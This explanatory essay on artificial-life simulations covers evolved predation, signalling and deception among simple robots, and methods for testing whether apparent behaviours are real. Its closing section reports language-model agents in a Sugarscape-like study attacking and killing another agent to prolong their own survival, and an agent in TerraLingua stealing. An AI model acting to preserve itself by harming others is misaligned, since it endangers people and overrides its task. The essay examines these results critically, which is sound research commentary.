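When Bejjani and colleagues halved the strength of attacks, agents attacked less often and killed fewer others per attack. The agents also moved and ate more, and the populations grew. Halving the strength again made little further difference. The researchers conclude that weaker attacks were less useful, so selection favoured them less and the agents became less skilful at them.

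The fall in kills per attack is weak evidence of lost skill, because killing a healthy adult now takes two hits instead of one. The fall in the number of attacks is more informative, because agents could still attack as often as before but did so less when attacks brought less benefit. This suggests that selection had been favouring attacks when they were at full strength, whether because they produced food or because they removed competitors.

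The designers could apply Yaeger's carcass test by scattering a victim's resources across the map instead of dropping them where it died. The total would stay the same, but the killer would lose its meal. If agents still attacked just as often after many generations, food from victims could not have been the main reason for killing. A simpler measurement would be the share of dropped biomass that goes to the killer within, say, ten steps.

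For now, I would call these agents killers, and possibly predators. The designers gave them the ability to kill, and evolution changed how often they used it. In PolyWorld, Yaeger at least reports seeing the cannibals eat one another, although his own test suggests that eating was not the main reason they lived as they did.

### Population cycles do not require evolution

A graph in which predators and prey rise and fall in turn looks like good evidence that something interesting has evolved. But the Lotka–Volterra equations, which can produce cycles like those of Ecotwin's deer and wolves without any learning, do not need evolution either:

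change in prey = a × prey − b × prey × predators

change in predators = c × prey × predators − d × predators

Here a is the rate at which prey multiply without predators, b is how readily predators kill them, c is how well predators turn prey into offspring, and d is the rate at which predators die. All four stay constant, so predators don't get better at hunting and prey don't get harder to catch.

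Ray showed the same thing in Tierra by turning mutation off and making every creature breed true. Evolution had produced the parasite, but host and parasite numbers still rose and fell in cycles without further evolution. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach, so their calls to one failed. These errors moved them towards the front of the reaper's queue, and they died, which let the hosts recover.

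Ecotwin's designers made its wolves predators from the start, so the population cycles of its wolves and deer are not evidence that predation evolved. The same applies to any simulation that starts with one species designed to hunt and another designed to flee.

Detecting an arms race requires looking for changes in what hunters and prey can do. Ray did this for parasites and hosts by pairing old and new genomes. The same method would work for the agents on the Ocean map. Researchers could save networks early and late in a run, then put late attackers among early victims and early attackers among late victims, keeping the numbers of agents equal so that crowding did not affect the result. If late victims survived early attackers better than early victims had, but lost this advantage against late attackers, both sides would have been evolving in response to each other.

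## Signalling by sound and other channels

Unlike a predator's attack, a call affects other creatures only if they respond to it. In simulations, a "sound" is usually just a number that one creature sends and others receive over a channel the designer supplied. Kadish, Risi and Beloff (2019), in *An artificial life approach to studying niche differentiation in soundscape ecology*, represent a sound as nine bits, one for each frequency band.

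*On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* describes NoiseWorld, a simulation with no fitness function. Robots reproduce when they come close together, and a random robot dies at each birth. Each robot still has a built-in channel on which it sends a signal and receives one from its nearest neighbour.

The timing of signals and the responses to them both have to evolve. Sending mostly belongs to the first degree of unprogrammed behaviour, like the timing of sleep in Avida. But a well-timed call may bring the caller no benefit, whereas well-timed sleep helps a creature whatever its neighbours do.

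### How a signal can get started

Suppose that a share x of a population calls on finding food, and a share y approaches when it hears a call. Calling costs c, and brings the caller a benefit b if others respond, perhaps because a group is safer while it eats. Approaching wastes k units of energy on meaningless noises, and brings g if the call really does come from food. Then

gain from calling = b × y − c

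gain from responding = g × x − k

If nobody calls and nobody responds, x and y are both zero, so the first caller loses c and the first responder loses k. With b and g at 4 and c and k at 1, each habit is beneficial only when more than a quarter of the population has the other. A population can therefore stay silent for ever, even though everyone would do better if they communicated. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes the same difficulty in evolved robots, where a signal or a response on its own is neutral or harmful and selection easily removes it.

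Cues can get signalling started. If a third of the creatures already make some noise while eating, responding to it brings a net gain of 4 × ⅓ − 1, or about 0.33, before any creature has evolved to call. Responders spread, and once they exceed a quarter of the population, making the noise on purpose is also advantageous. The noise is then a signal, because selection favours it for its effect on listeners.

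Signalling can also begin with a response that already exists for some other reason. In one species of water mite, males court by moving their legs rapidly, which makes the water vibrate. Biologists have argued that this signal exploits a response to vibrations that females already used to find prey.

### A signal made of movement

Quinn (2001), in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, objected that earlier simulations could not show either route because their signals had no use except as signals, and the sense that received them detected nothing else. He therefore evolved simulated robots with no communication channel, only two wheels and eight infrared sensors with a range of just under 5 centimetres.

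Two robots started within range of each other and had ten seconds to travel 25 centimetres together without losing contact or colliding. Each robot could sense roughly how close the other was, but not which way it was facing, because the robots were round. Both received the same score, which rewarded distance travelled and penalised separation and collisions. Quinn evolved 30 populations for 2,000 generations each, and 27 of them solved the task.

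In all 27, one robot led and the other followed, though neither was born to either role. Quinn analysed one of these populations in detail:

1. Both robots turn anticlockwise until they are almost facing each other.
2. The robot that finishes turning first moves up close to its partner, then rocks back and forth.
3. The partner, still turning, detects something very close to its left front side. It finishes its turn and reverses.
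4. The first robot drives forward after it, so the leader travels backwards.

The rocking robot's closeness works as a signal, and Quinn traced its effect through the network. If the sensor in front of the left wheel is fully active for three time steps in a row, a neuron fires and leads the robot to reverse. If a sensor nearer the front activates first, the robot moves forward instead and so produces the signal itself.

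This behaviour developed from collision avoidance in the early generations. By generation 20, robots drove straight ahead. Between generations 50 and 100, they evolved to avoid collisions, but two robots that met head-on got stuck, each repeatedly edging forward and backing off. By generation 110, some robots backed away after a long time close to another. This cleared the way for the other robot, which drove forward again and so ended up following.

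Reversing was useful at that point only because other robots already drove forward by default. Once reversing had evolved, selection favoured robots that were better at provoking it. The complete exchange took over a thousand more generations to develop.

This is a good example of the third degree of unprogrammed behaviour, since Quinn supplied the wheels and sensors for moving about, not for signalling. However, a good score required coordination, and the scoring gave the partners no reason to mislead each other. The detailed history covers only one of the 27 successful populations.

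### Mating calls, dialects and frequency bands

Quinn criticised Werner and Dyer's *Evolution of Communication in Artificial Organisms* (1991), among other experiments. According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the females could see males and make sounds, while the males were blind but could hear. The females could not move, so males had to find them to mate. The simulation did not rank the animals by score, but males that understood the sounds found females sooner and left more offspring.

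The networks began with random connections, and the population gradually got better at finding mates. Werner and Dyer designed the environment to favour meaningful signals but did not choose what each sound meant. Several "dialects" evolved and competed. A male that followed one dialect would presumably go the wrong way when a female used another, so the dialects became barriers to mating and helped to form separate subspecies. When the researchers added a physical barrier that let some animals through, a separate subspecies could survive behind it indefinitely.

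Werner returned to mating calls in *Too many love songs* (1997) to explain why animal songs are so varied. Males sang, and each female decided whether to mate based on preferences that evolved along with the songs. The songs varied and changed most when females combined an inherited preference with a desire for surprise. This variety may be easier to explain than the first dialects, because a preference for novelty puts common songs at a disadvantage.

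Kadish and colleagues tested whether the need to recognise one's own species could also lead species to divide up a range of frequencies. Each of the two species had a population of 50 sender networks and another of 50 receiver networks. A sender had to encode a three-bit message in the nine frequency bands. A receiver had to judge whether the sender belonged to its own species and, if so, decode the message.

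The species moved into largely separate bands, mostly within the first 50 to 100 generations. In one run, one species ended up using bands 0, 2 and 4 and the other bands 1, 5 and 7. By then receivers typically identified the sender's species about 80% of the time. Kadish and colleagues ran 20 simulations, and another 20 in which receivers knew the sender's species in advance. The signals separated significantly less in the second set.

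The score rewarded receivers for telling the species apart but did not specify which bands a species should use, so of these two results only the division of the bands counts as unprogrammed.

### When calling pays

Reggia, Schulz and colleagues (2001), in *Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling in an Artificial World*, programmed the calls and responses themselves, so their experiment tested whether agents would evolve to use signals, not how signals originate. One gene turned food calls on or off, and another did the same for predator warnings. Each gene controlled both calling and listening, so every listener also called.

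The world was a grid of 60 by 60 cells. Agents could see three cells ahead and hear calls from six cells away. Predators also heard the calls and moved towards them, which made calling dangerous. Every population began without callers. In a world with no food or predators to call about, mutation alone brought each gene to about 50%, which served as a baseline. With 20 predators and eight rich food sites, about 90% of agents ended up using both kinds of call.

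Calling depended on having other agents within hearing range. In populations of 50 or fewer, it did not rise above the baseline, while in populations of 100 or more, almost every agent called about something. Reggia and colleagues had roughly predicted this. If half of a population of 50 calls about food, the nearest other caller is about six cells away on average, which is at the limit of hearing range.

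Whether agents evolved food calls also depended on how the food was distributed. When the researchers divided 1,600 units of food among 4 to 16 sites, nearly all agents evolved to call. Each site was hard to find but held enough for several agents. With 40 sites or more, selection worked against calling, because agents could easily find food themselves and a call only brought competitors to a small meal.

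The way Reggia and colleagues chose parents had an unexpected effect on predator warnings. To produce offspring, the program picked a few candidates and bred from the two with the most stored food. If it picked only two candidates, both became parents, so food made no difference and an agent needed only to survive. With more candidates, stored food worked as a fitness function. In these runs, only predator calls could evolve:

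| Candidates | Share of agents that warned | Average food store: silent agents | Average food store: agents that warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 22% | 15 | 13 |
| 5 | 8% | 15 | 12 |
| 10 | 4% | 15 | 10 |

With two candidates, agents that warned and heeded warnings were killed by predators about 22% less often than silent agents, but starved about 38% more often because they spent so much time fleeing. Overall they died slightly less often, which was enough for warnings to spread. When breeding also depended on food, the time lost to fleeing mattered far more. With ten candidates, warnings fell far below the 50% that mutation alone would produce, so selection must have been removing them.

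An experimenter might reasonably add a reward for food to a simulation without expecting it to affect alarm calls. Reggia and colleagues warn that the choice of selection method can change which signals evolve, but they do not treat either method as the correct one.

More agents also called about food when their parents were neighbours. With eight sites of only 10 units each, 32% called when the program chose two parents at random and scattered their young, compared with 89% when it chose two neighbouring parents and placed the young nearby. Callers attracted one another to food, so a caller's nearest neighbour was more likely to be another caller, and the two often bred together.

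Reggia and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments leave out cheats, agents that follow others' calls to food but don't call when they find it themselves. Such agents should do better than callers when competing with unrelated individuals, so the calls that evolved might not have survived if silent listeners had been possible.

### Why relatives call

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 why selection can favour helping another creature at a cost to oneself. A gene for helping spreads if

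r × b > c

Here c is the helper's loss in offspring, b is the recipients' total gain, and r is their relatedness to the helper, which measures how much more likely they are than random members of the population to carry the same genes. It is 1 for clones, ½ for full siblings and 0 for unrelated individuals. If a caller loses 2 offspring by making a food call and its listeners gain 5, a gene for calling to full siblings will spread, because ½ × 5 is 2.5, which is more than 2. If the listeners are half-siblings, ¼ × 5 is 1.25, which is less than 2, so selection favours silence.

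Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, varied relatedness. They simulated colonies of ten robots in a square arena three metres wide, with one source of food and one of poison. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close. Each robot could turn on a blue light that the others could see from a distance.

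Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. The blue light used no energy, but drawing attention to food could still lower a robot's score, because only eight of the ten robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed one another away.

Each robot had a simple network with 30 connections, which were random in the first generation. The ten robots in a colony were clones in some experiments and unrelated in others. The researchers bred either from the best 20% of individual robots or from robots in the best 20% of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, with 100 colonies evolving for 500 generations, and compared the results with those from colonies whose blue lights they had disabled.

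| Colony members | Selection among | Colony performance compared with no blue lights | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | colonies | better | signals near food or near poison |
| Clones | individuals | better | the same, with weaker poison signals |
| Unrelated | colonies | better | the same, with weaker poison signals |
| Unrelated | individuals | worse | blue light away from food |

Hamilton's rule fits this pattern well. Clones have a relatedness (r) of 1, so selection favours signalling whenever the others gain more in total than the signaller loses. For unrelated robots under individual selection, r is zero, so no benefit to others can make up for a loss to the signaller.

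The unrelated robots that evolved under colony selection are only an apparent exception, because every robot in a successful colony had the same chance of becoming a parent, however much it had eaten itself. If a robot loses 2 points by signalling and its companions gain 5 in total, the colony gains 3, so the signaller is more likely to breed even though it gets less food.

### Two signalling systems

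When the robots in a colony were clones and selection acted on whole colonies, robots evolved to light up near food in 12 of the 20 repeats and near poison in the other eight. Robots approached blue light in all 12 populations that signalled food and avoided it in seven of the eight that signalled poison.

Food signals worked better than poison signals, with an average performance of 259.6 compared with 197.0, but none of the eight populations that signalled poison switched to signalling food in the last 200 generations. A robot that began to light up near food would have driven away companions that had evolved to avoid blue light, and a robot that began to approach blue light would have ended up at the poison. The origin of signalling faces the same obstacle, but here the population already had a signal, though a poor one.

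Clones under colony selection lit up 82.3% of the time when they detected poison. In the other two treatments where signalling helped, the rates were much lower, at 18.3% for clones under individual selection and 24.0% for unrelated robots under colony selection. Four populations in those two treatments did switch from poison signals to food signals in the last 200 generations, probably because a rarely used signal is easier to give up.

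### Misleading lights

Unrelated robots under individual selection tended to light up when they were far from food. Robots in 17 of the 20 repeats were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues think the attraction evolved earlier, when robots turned their lights on at random.

A light that flashes at random can be a very useful cue, because it shows where a robot is. If six of a robot's nine companions have already found the food and all nine flash at random, two-thirds of the flashes come from the food. The patch where robots can feed covers only about 2% of the arena, so heading for a flash is far better than heading for a random spot. In a separate experiment, the researchers forced robots to flash at random, and the others evolved to approach the light.

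This also weakens Quinn's objection to built-in channels. The blue light's only use was to influence other robots, but it still revealed a robot's position, which was enough for a response to evolve before any signal did.

Once robots approached blue light, a robot that lit up away from the food could lure competitors to the wrong place. Floreano and colleagues call this deceptive. The word describes the effect on the other robots, since a network with 30 connections surely had no intention to deceive. *After 150 years of watching* concludes that behaviour that functions as deception may emerge at low levels of complexity, so deception alone is a poor measure of how sophisticated an animal is.

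Robots seem to have been following lights to places without food. If they had only stopped lighting up at the food, and their lights elsewhere did no harm, the colonies should have done about as well as those without blue lights, but they did significantly worse. The robots' attraction to blue light also weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if following it had become a disadvantage.

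### Robots that hide their food

A robot can also protect its food by revealing less information. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied this in an arena with a food source and robots that could emit blue light. They report that within a few generations the robots were good at finding food but still flashed at random, so they revealed the food's position without having evolved to signal it.

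According to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, after about 500 generations around 60% of the robots never lit up near food, but around 10% lit up there most of the time. Responses to blue light varied just as much, with about a third of the robots strongly attracted to it and another third avoiding it.

Secrecy probably stays incomplete because selection for it weakens as it spreads. When most robots hide their food, a blue light is a poor guide to where food is, and fewer robots follow it. A robot that still lights up while eating then attracts little competition, so selection against it is weak and mutation can keep such robots in the population. Selection on how robots respond to the light would also weaken, since approaching or avoiding it makes little difference once it is uninformative.

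Rivals can sometimes exchange honest signals if dishonest ones cost too much. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed this in 1975 as the handicap principle. Suppose that a threat display wins an animal a benefit of g, and costs a strong animal s and a weak one w. Only strong animals gain from displaying if

s < g < w

Other animals can then rely on the display even though they are competing with the animal that makes it. No similar mechanism could keep the robots' blue lights reliable, because the robots gave up nothing to produce them.

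### Callers that listen to themselves

In all these experiments, a signal matters because of its effect on others. But an animal usually hears its own calls too, and in *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, Nunley (2026) asks whether hearing one's own calls can help the caller. He included this feedback in a task loosely based on vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for eagles and leopards and hide from each in different places.

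Two agents move around a world of 16 cells, each of which has one of two kinds of cover. Every 150 time steps a predator attacks, and only one kind of cover is safe. One agent, the sentinel, gets a warning that identifies the safe kind. The other has to rely on the sentinel's calls. A call is either on or off. Each agent has a single input for sound, which adds its partner's call to its own call from the time step before.

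Each agent's network has five neurons whose activity changes gradually. For each neuron,

τ × (rate of change of activity) = −activity + total input

where τ sets how slowly the neuron reacts. Without input, its activity fades. An agent's own call is one of its inputs, so calling can keep up a state that would otherwise die away. Connections between the five neurons can do the same job without any sound.

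Nunley scored each network on 20 trials of five attacks:

score = 0.9 × survival in the worst trial + 0.1 × average survival

A single bad trial therefore ruins the score. A pair with full survival in 19 trials and half in the other gets only about 0.55. Out of more than 2,000 evolutionary runs, 112 produced a network with a perfect score, and Nunley analysed those. He identified three main strategies:

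- Safety callers, 39% of the total, called once they had reached safe cover.
- Alarm callers, 22%, called whenever there was a threat, and could escape without hearing themselves.
- Self-regulatory callers, 20%, also called during a threat, but needed to hear their own call to keep responding differently to safe and unsafe cover.

The other 21 networks fitted none of these. Five called from safety but depended on hearing themselves, four called only when in danger, and twelve showed no steady difference in calling, although they too survived less well without communication. Among all the networks that called during a threat, 47% depended on hearing themselves, compared with 10% of those that called from safety. Nunley suggests that a network that calls from safety has already escaped, so the sound can no longer help it do so.

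He then returned the networks to the full task and blocked parts of what the agents could hear. With nothing blocked, all of them scored 1.

| Strategy | Networks | Cannot hear itself | Cannot hear partner | Hears neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety calling | 44 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Alarm calling | 25 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Self-regulatory calling | 22 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Being unable to hear the partner's calls hurt all three groups equally, but being unable to hear their own calls hurt the self-regulatory callers far more than the others. This is good evidence that their calls both guided the partner and sustained the caller's own escape. The evidence is only partly independent, because Nunley had already sorted the networks by whether a single agent's behaviour changed when it could not hear itself. The new test shows that this difference also affects survival in the full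 task.

The design leaves some doubt about whether the self-regulatory callers needed the timing of their own calls or only the extra sound. Because the two calls arrive as one sum, an agent that cannot hear itself also receives less sound overall than it did while its network was evolving. Nunley could test this by replacing the agent's own call with a constant input of the same average strength. If the agent then escaped normally, it would have needed the extra input but not the timing.

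It is also unclear how the calls direct the partner to the right cover. A call that means only "predator" or "I am safe" doesn't identify which of the two kinds of cover is safe, and the partner cannot have guessed correctly through all 100 attacks. The calls must have differed between the two kinds of threat. For example, a sentinel might call for one and stay silent for the other. Nunley averaged each network's calls over the two kinds of cover when he classified it, which would hide such a difference.

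The designer supplied much of the setup, including the sound channel, the feedback from an agent's own call, the warning and a score for survival. The partners were clones, so neither stood to gain by misleading the other. Agents evolved the use of their own calls to control their movements, which the score did not directly reward. Nunley notes that the sound may have served as extra memory for a network of only five neurons, and that larger networks might not need it. The percentages describe only about the best 5% of runs.

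### A scent that joined two agents

In earlier simulations, researchers at the University of Amsterdam had found that the activity of evolved networks oscillated, and did so faster near food than near predators. In *Evolutionary computation for bottom-up hypothesis generation on emotion and communication*, Hesp, Heerebout and Phaf (2021) tested whether evolution would turn these oscillations into a signal. They started with a network that already oscillated, placed two copies of it in the same world, and gave them a new scent that they could release and smell. If either agent died, the program removed both.

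The oscillations did not become a signal. In the final population, pairs whose networks oscillated had an average fitness of 2,169, compared with 4,740 for pairs whose networks did not. The population did evolve to use the scent, however. Its average fitness was 3,525, compared with 2,344 for a population without the scent, and fell to about 2,300 when the researchers cut the connections that carried the scent.

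The fittest agents used the scent to stay close together. They repeatedly moved towards each other, passed and turned back. Near food or a predator, they began circling, and drifted towards the food or away from the predator as they did so. Hesp and colleagues think that the circling made it hard for predators to home in on either agent. When one agent was near something that the other could not yet smell, the other changed its behaviour, but in much the same way for food as for a predator.

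Nearly all the advantage came from four of the 36 pairs, which had an average fitness of 12,335. The other 32 averaged about 2,420, hardly better than the agents without the scent. Hesp and colleagues describe only one final population of each kind, so it is hard to know how often this way of moving together would evolve again.

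## Testing whether an apparent behaviour is real

Words like "hunting" and "calling" describe a behaviour by its purpose, but an observer sees only creatures that move, flash or send numbers. A creature that follows another may be hunting it, or both may be heading for the same food.

*Emergent Behaviors from a Large-Scale Life Simulation*, an undated web page, describes up to 2,000 simulated cells that live on islands and reproduce by mating. The developers supplied flags that a cell switches on to feed, attack or mate, and a free message it can broadcast to its neighbours. To show that the cells communicate, they fixed one cell in place and forced it to broadcast the attack signal. A second cell went round it to reach some food. When they restarted the same pair from the same positions and forced the first cell to broadcast the feed signal instead, the second cell moved towards it.

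This comparison is better evidence than a film of two cells meeting, because only the signal differed between the trials. But it shows just one cell's response to each of two signals. It cannot establish how many cells respond this way, whether the response would evolve again, whether cells send these signals at useful moments unforced, or whether any cell benefits. The developers also show no trial with a silent neighbour, so the second cell might have gone round the first even without a signal.

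The two signals may be only cues, which reveal what a cell is doing but did not evolve to influence others. A cell must switch on its attack flag to attack and its feed flag to eat, so the flags would reveal its behaviour either way. The free message has no use except communication, but the developers did not test what any of the messages meant.

Four questions help to decide whether an apparent behaviour is real:

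1. Does it recur across runs?
2. Does it disappear when the experimenter removes its suspected cause?
3. Does it increase survival or reproduction?
4. Would it appear without selection?

A behaviour can be real without passing all four. A harmful habit fails the third, for example, but may still have a clear cause.

### Repeated runs and selective reporting

If a behaviour appears in all of n independent runs, the lowest true frequency that is reasonably compatible with this, at the usual 95% level, is

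0.05^(1/n)

When a behaviour appears in every run of a simulation, the number of runs determines the lower 95% confidence limit on how often it occurs. For a single run this limit is 5%, so the behaviour might be very rare. The limit is 47% for four out of four runs, the result in several of Bejjani and colleagues' comparisons, and 86% for 20 out of 20.

This calculation works only if researchers report every run. If a behaviour has a 5% chance of appearing in each run, someone who watches 20 runs has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. If they publish only a run in which it appears, readers can't tell it from a reliable result.

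The same problem arises within a run, because an observer who watches thousands of creatures and decides afterwards what counts as striking will nearly always find something. The developers of the cells say they present "some of" the behaviours they saw. *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026), an account by the technology company Cognizant of a world populated by language models, offers "some of the strongest examples" from the world's first week.

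It isn't dishonest to show only a successful run. Runs in which everything starves are dull to watch, and one good example is enough to show that a behaviour can happen, though not how often. To show how often, researchers need to define the behaviour before they start and publish the failures too, as Beckmann and colleagues did when they reported sleep in 37 of 50 runs.

### Removing the suspected cause

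An experimenter who thinks that creatures gather because they hear calls can mute the calls in a population that evolved with them, to test whether the creatures now depend on calls to gather. Evolving a new population without calls tests whether creatures could evolve another way to gather.

Muting a communication channel can give misleading results because neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, as Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. A network that has always received some sound may fail in silence even if the sound carried no useful information. Nunley's tests, in which he blocked what his agents could hear, are open to this objection. Lowe and colleagues recommend training agents from scratch with and without the channel.

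An experimenter can also shuffle the messages, so that a creature hears as much as before but at the wrong times. If it does equally well, the content of the messages probably didn't matter.

### Does the behaviour help?

Comparing creatures that call with creatures that don't can make calling look like a large advantage even when it does nothing. Suppose that well-fed creatures leave four offspring and hungry ones leave one, whether or not they call. If two-thirds of the callers are well fed but only a third of the silent creatures are, callers will average three offspring and silent creatures two, a difference due entirely to food.

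A fairer test is to copy a creature many times, disable calling in half the copies, release them all into the same world and count each group's descendants. Beckmann and colleagues came close to this when they replaced the sleep instructions with an inert one and compared how common the sleep and inert instructions became.

An experimenter studying signals has to test senders and receivers separately, because one may gain at the other's expense. The cell that approached the false feed signal found no food, and the cell that sent it was stuck in place and gained nothing obvious.

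### Neutral shadows

Some patterns appear simply because creatures are born, mutate and die. Bedau and Packard therefore developed a way to measure how much of a population's evolution is due to selection. It uses a neutral shadow, a second population that matches the first except that chance decides which creatures reproduce and die:

1. Start both populations with the same genomes.
2. Whenever a creature in the real population reproduces, let a randomly chosen creature in the shadow reproduce, with the same mutation rate.
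3. Whenever a creature in the real population dies, remove a random one from the shadow.
4. At regular intervals, count the carriers of each gene in both populations. The running total of these counts is the gene's activity.
5. Compare the two sets of totals, and find the level above which a gene is more likely to have lasted because it was useful than by chance.

The researcher can also count species or whole genomes instead of genes. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, used such totals to compare artificial systems with the biosphere. Two of the usual statistics are

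new activity = number of genes that have just crossed the threshold ÷ number of genes present

mean cumulative activity = total activity of all genes ÷ number of genes present

As an invented example, take a population with three genes of interest and a threshold of 80:

| Gene | Carriers at four successive counts | Final activity |
|---|---|---|
| Calling | 5, 20, 60, 90 | 175 |
| Spinning | 5, 18, 40, 60 | 123 |
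| Pale colour | 5, 8, 6, 3 | 22 |

The gene for calling crosses the threshold at the third count, when its total reaches 85, and the gene for spinning crosses it at the fourth. New activity is therefore ⅓ at each of those counts. Mean cumulative activity at the end is 320 ÷ 3, or about 107.

Chance could easily explain why the gene for pale colour spread, but probably not why the genes for spinning and calling did. Even so, spinning may be useless. Its gene may have spread only because many of the creatures that carried it also carried the gene for calling. To find out, the experimenter would have to disable spinning and see whether the creatures left fewer descendants.

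In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish applied the method to a mathematical model of evolving species. He subtracted each species' shadow population from its real one before adding up the activity. Earlier studies of the model had used an arbitrary threshold of 10 individuals. Standish raised it to 50 because the real and shadow results were nearly equal between 10 and 50. Keeping the threshold at 10 would have meant attributing to selection successes that were just as common without it.

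Researchers have mostly used these statistics to ask whether a whole system keeps producing useful novelty. Standish reports that the fossil record showed unbounded growth in diversity along with continuing new activity, while none of the artificial systems Bedau had tested did. Channon later classified evolution in Geb, his own simulated world, as unbounded. But a system can score well on these measures even when an observer misunderstands what its creatures are doing.

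A shadow population would be a useful comparison for the simulated cells. Late in one simulation, cells with similar colours, which reflect similar genes, lived in the same regions. The developers treat this as evidence of separate species, but acknowledge that they expected some clustering because cells have to touch to mate. A shadow population whose young also appeared beside their parents would probably form patches too, so only clustering beyond that level would need another explanation.

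### Messages that nobody uses

Communication needs its own test because a message can carry information that no agent acts on. Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what another agent does.

One measure of positive signalling is speaker consistency, which compares how often a message m and the sender's next action a occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

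SC = Σ p(a, m) × ln [p(a, m) ÷ (p(a) × p(m))]

The sum runs over all combinations of action and message and includes nothing about the listener. If a creature always sends A before turning left and B before turning right, and does each half the time, SC is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it chooses its messages at random, SC is 0.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent's reward depended on both agents' actions. The rewards changed at random every round. Both agents could see the rewards, and they exchanged messages before acting. The agents seemed to be announcing their plans, because in the smallest games, with two actions each, speaker consistency (SC), a measure of how strongly an agent's messages are related to its own next action, was 0.202, compared with about 0.001 for random messages.

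The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The agents could learn nothing from the messages they received, yet the SC of the messages they sent was 0.198, and their average reward was almost the same (1.42 compared with 1.43).

The correlation came from the design of the networks. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. To act well, these layers had to separate situations that called for different actions, so the agent's messages also differed between those situations. Even when the researchers did not train the message output, SC was 0.171. When they gave actions and messages separate networks, SC fell to 0.028.

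Evolved creatures often use one small network to control both movement and sound, so a creature could easily end up making a particular sound whenever it attacks. The sound might look like a signal even if no other creature has ever responded to it.

To measure positive listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication. The experimenter holds a situation fixed, substitutes each possible message in turn, and records the probability p(a | m) that the listener takes each action:

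CIC = average over situations of Σ p(m) × p(a | m) × ln [p(a | m) ÷ p(a)]

Here a is the listener's action. It is important to calculate the score separately for each situation, because pooling the data can hide a link between message and action. Suppose message A sends a hungry listener left and a thirsty one right, while message B does the reverse. If hunger and thirst are equally common, the pooled score is 0, even though the score within each state can be as high as 0.69.

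A message with no effect scores 0 by this formula, but the published values have a baseline of 1.386 for the smallest games (ln 4, for the four possible messages), so only the amount above the baseline is informative. The score was within 2% of the baseline in 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The agents probably ignored the messages because they could already predict what the other agent would do almost as well from the visible rewards.

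Researchers define listening differently. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes it as a signal's effect on the receiver's state and behaviour. *Emergent Language* (2024) also counts a receiver as listening if it processes a message but disregards it. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter version. A test based on behaviour is more useful for artificial ecosystems, because selection can't act on a message that changes nothing.

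By that standard, the cell that responded to the forced signals was listening. The trials did not test for positive signalling, because the developers chose the messages.

### Worlds populated by language models

Some recent simulated worlds use large language models to control their agents. These models have learned from human text, so they start with habits that a newly evolved network lacks. The designer also gives them a prompt that describes the world and the available actions. The claim that nobody designed a behaviour is therefore weaker for these agents than for a population that began with random networks.

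In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight models in a world based on Sugarscape, an older simulation in which agents compete for resources on a grid. In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. The prompt included the rules that agents without energy die and that agents could "attack and kill" others to take their energy. An agent standing still used one unit per step, so killing the other agent could extend its life by at most about 20 steps.

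| Model | Trials with an attack | With "You are a player in a simulation game" added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| The other five | 0% | 0% |

The paper's text describes the Gemini 2.5 Flash result the opposite way from its table. Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but all the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests six per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it. A difference that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so even this result, the most striking in the table, needs repeating.

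No prompt told the agents to survive, but Masumori and Ikegami argue that the models show survival instincts. Replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" made little difference in preliminary tests. In another experiment, they told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o complied every time when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through poison that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went through the poison every time.

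Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned survival reasoning from human writing. This is plausible, but it means the behaviour did not evolve in the simulation. Reproduction required 150 units and the two agents had 20 each, so selection could not act. They also think GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" suggests its attacks elsewhere reflected a real instinct, but the model may equally have been continuing the kind of story the prompt suggested.

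Cognizant's TerraLingua is a more ambitious case, because its agents reproduce and leave written texts, or artefacts, that later generations can read. After it had run publicly for a week, Cognizant reported a poetic tradition, breeding quotas and a revolt against them, and a long-running rivalry that began with a theft. The company wrote that "none of these behaviors were designed".

That is fair in that nobody seems to have written a rule for breeding quotas. But *TerraLingua* (2026), a research paper published months before the public launch, shows how much the designers had already supplied. Agents could take energy from one another, reproduce and write. In the default prompt, the designers told them they had no set goal, then suggested that they might "explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight". Agents also inherited traits such as dominance and reproductive drive. The public version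 may differ, but Cognizant mentions one agent's fertility score, so it seems to have kept at least the reproductive trait.

The agent that robbed its neighbours was named "bad_troll". In the version that the paper describes, the prompt begins by telling an agent its name, so the name alone could easily have prompted the language model to steal, without any evolution.

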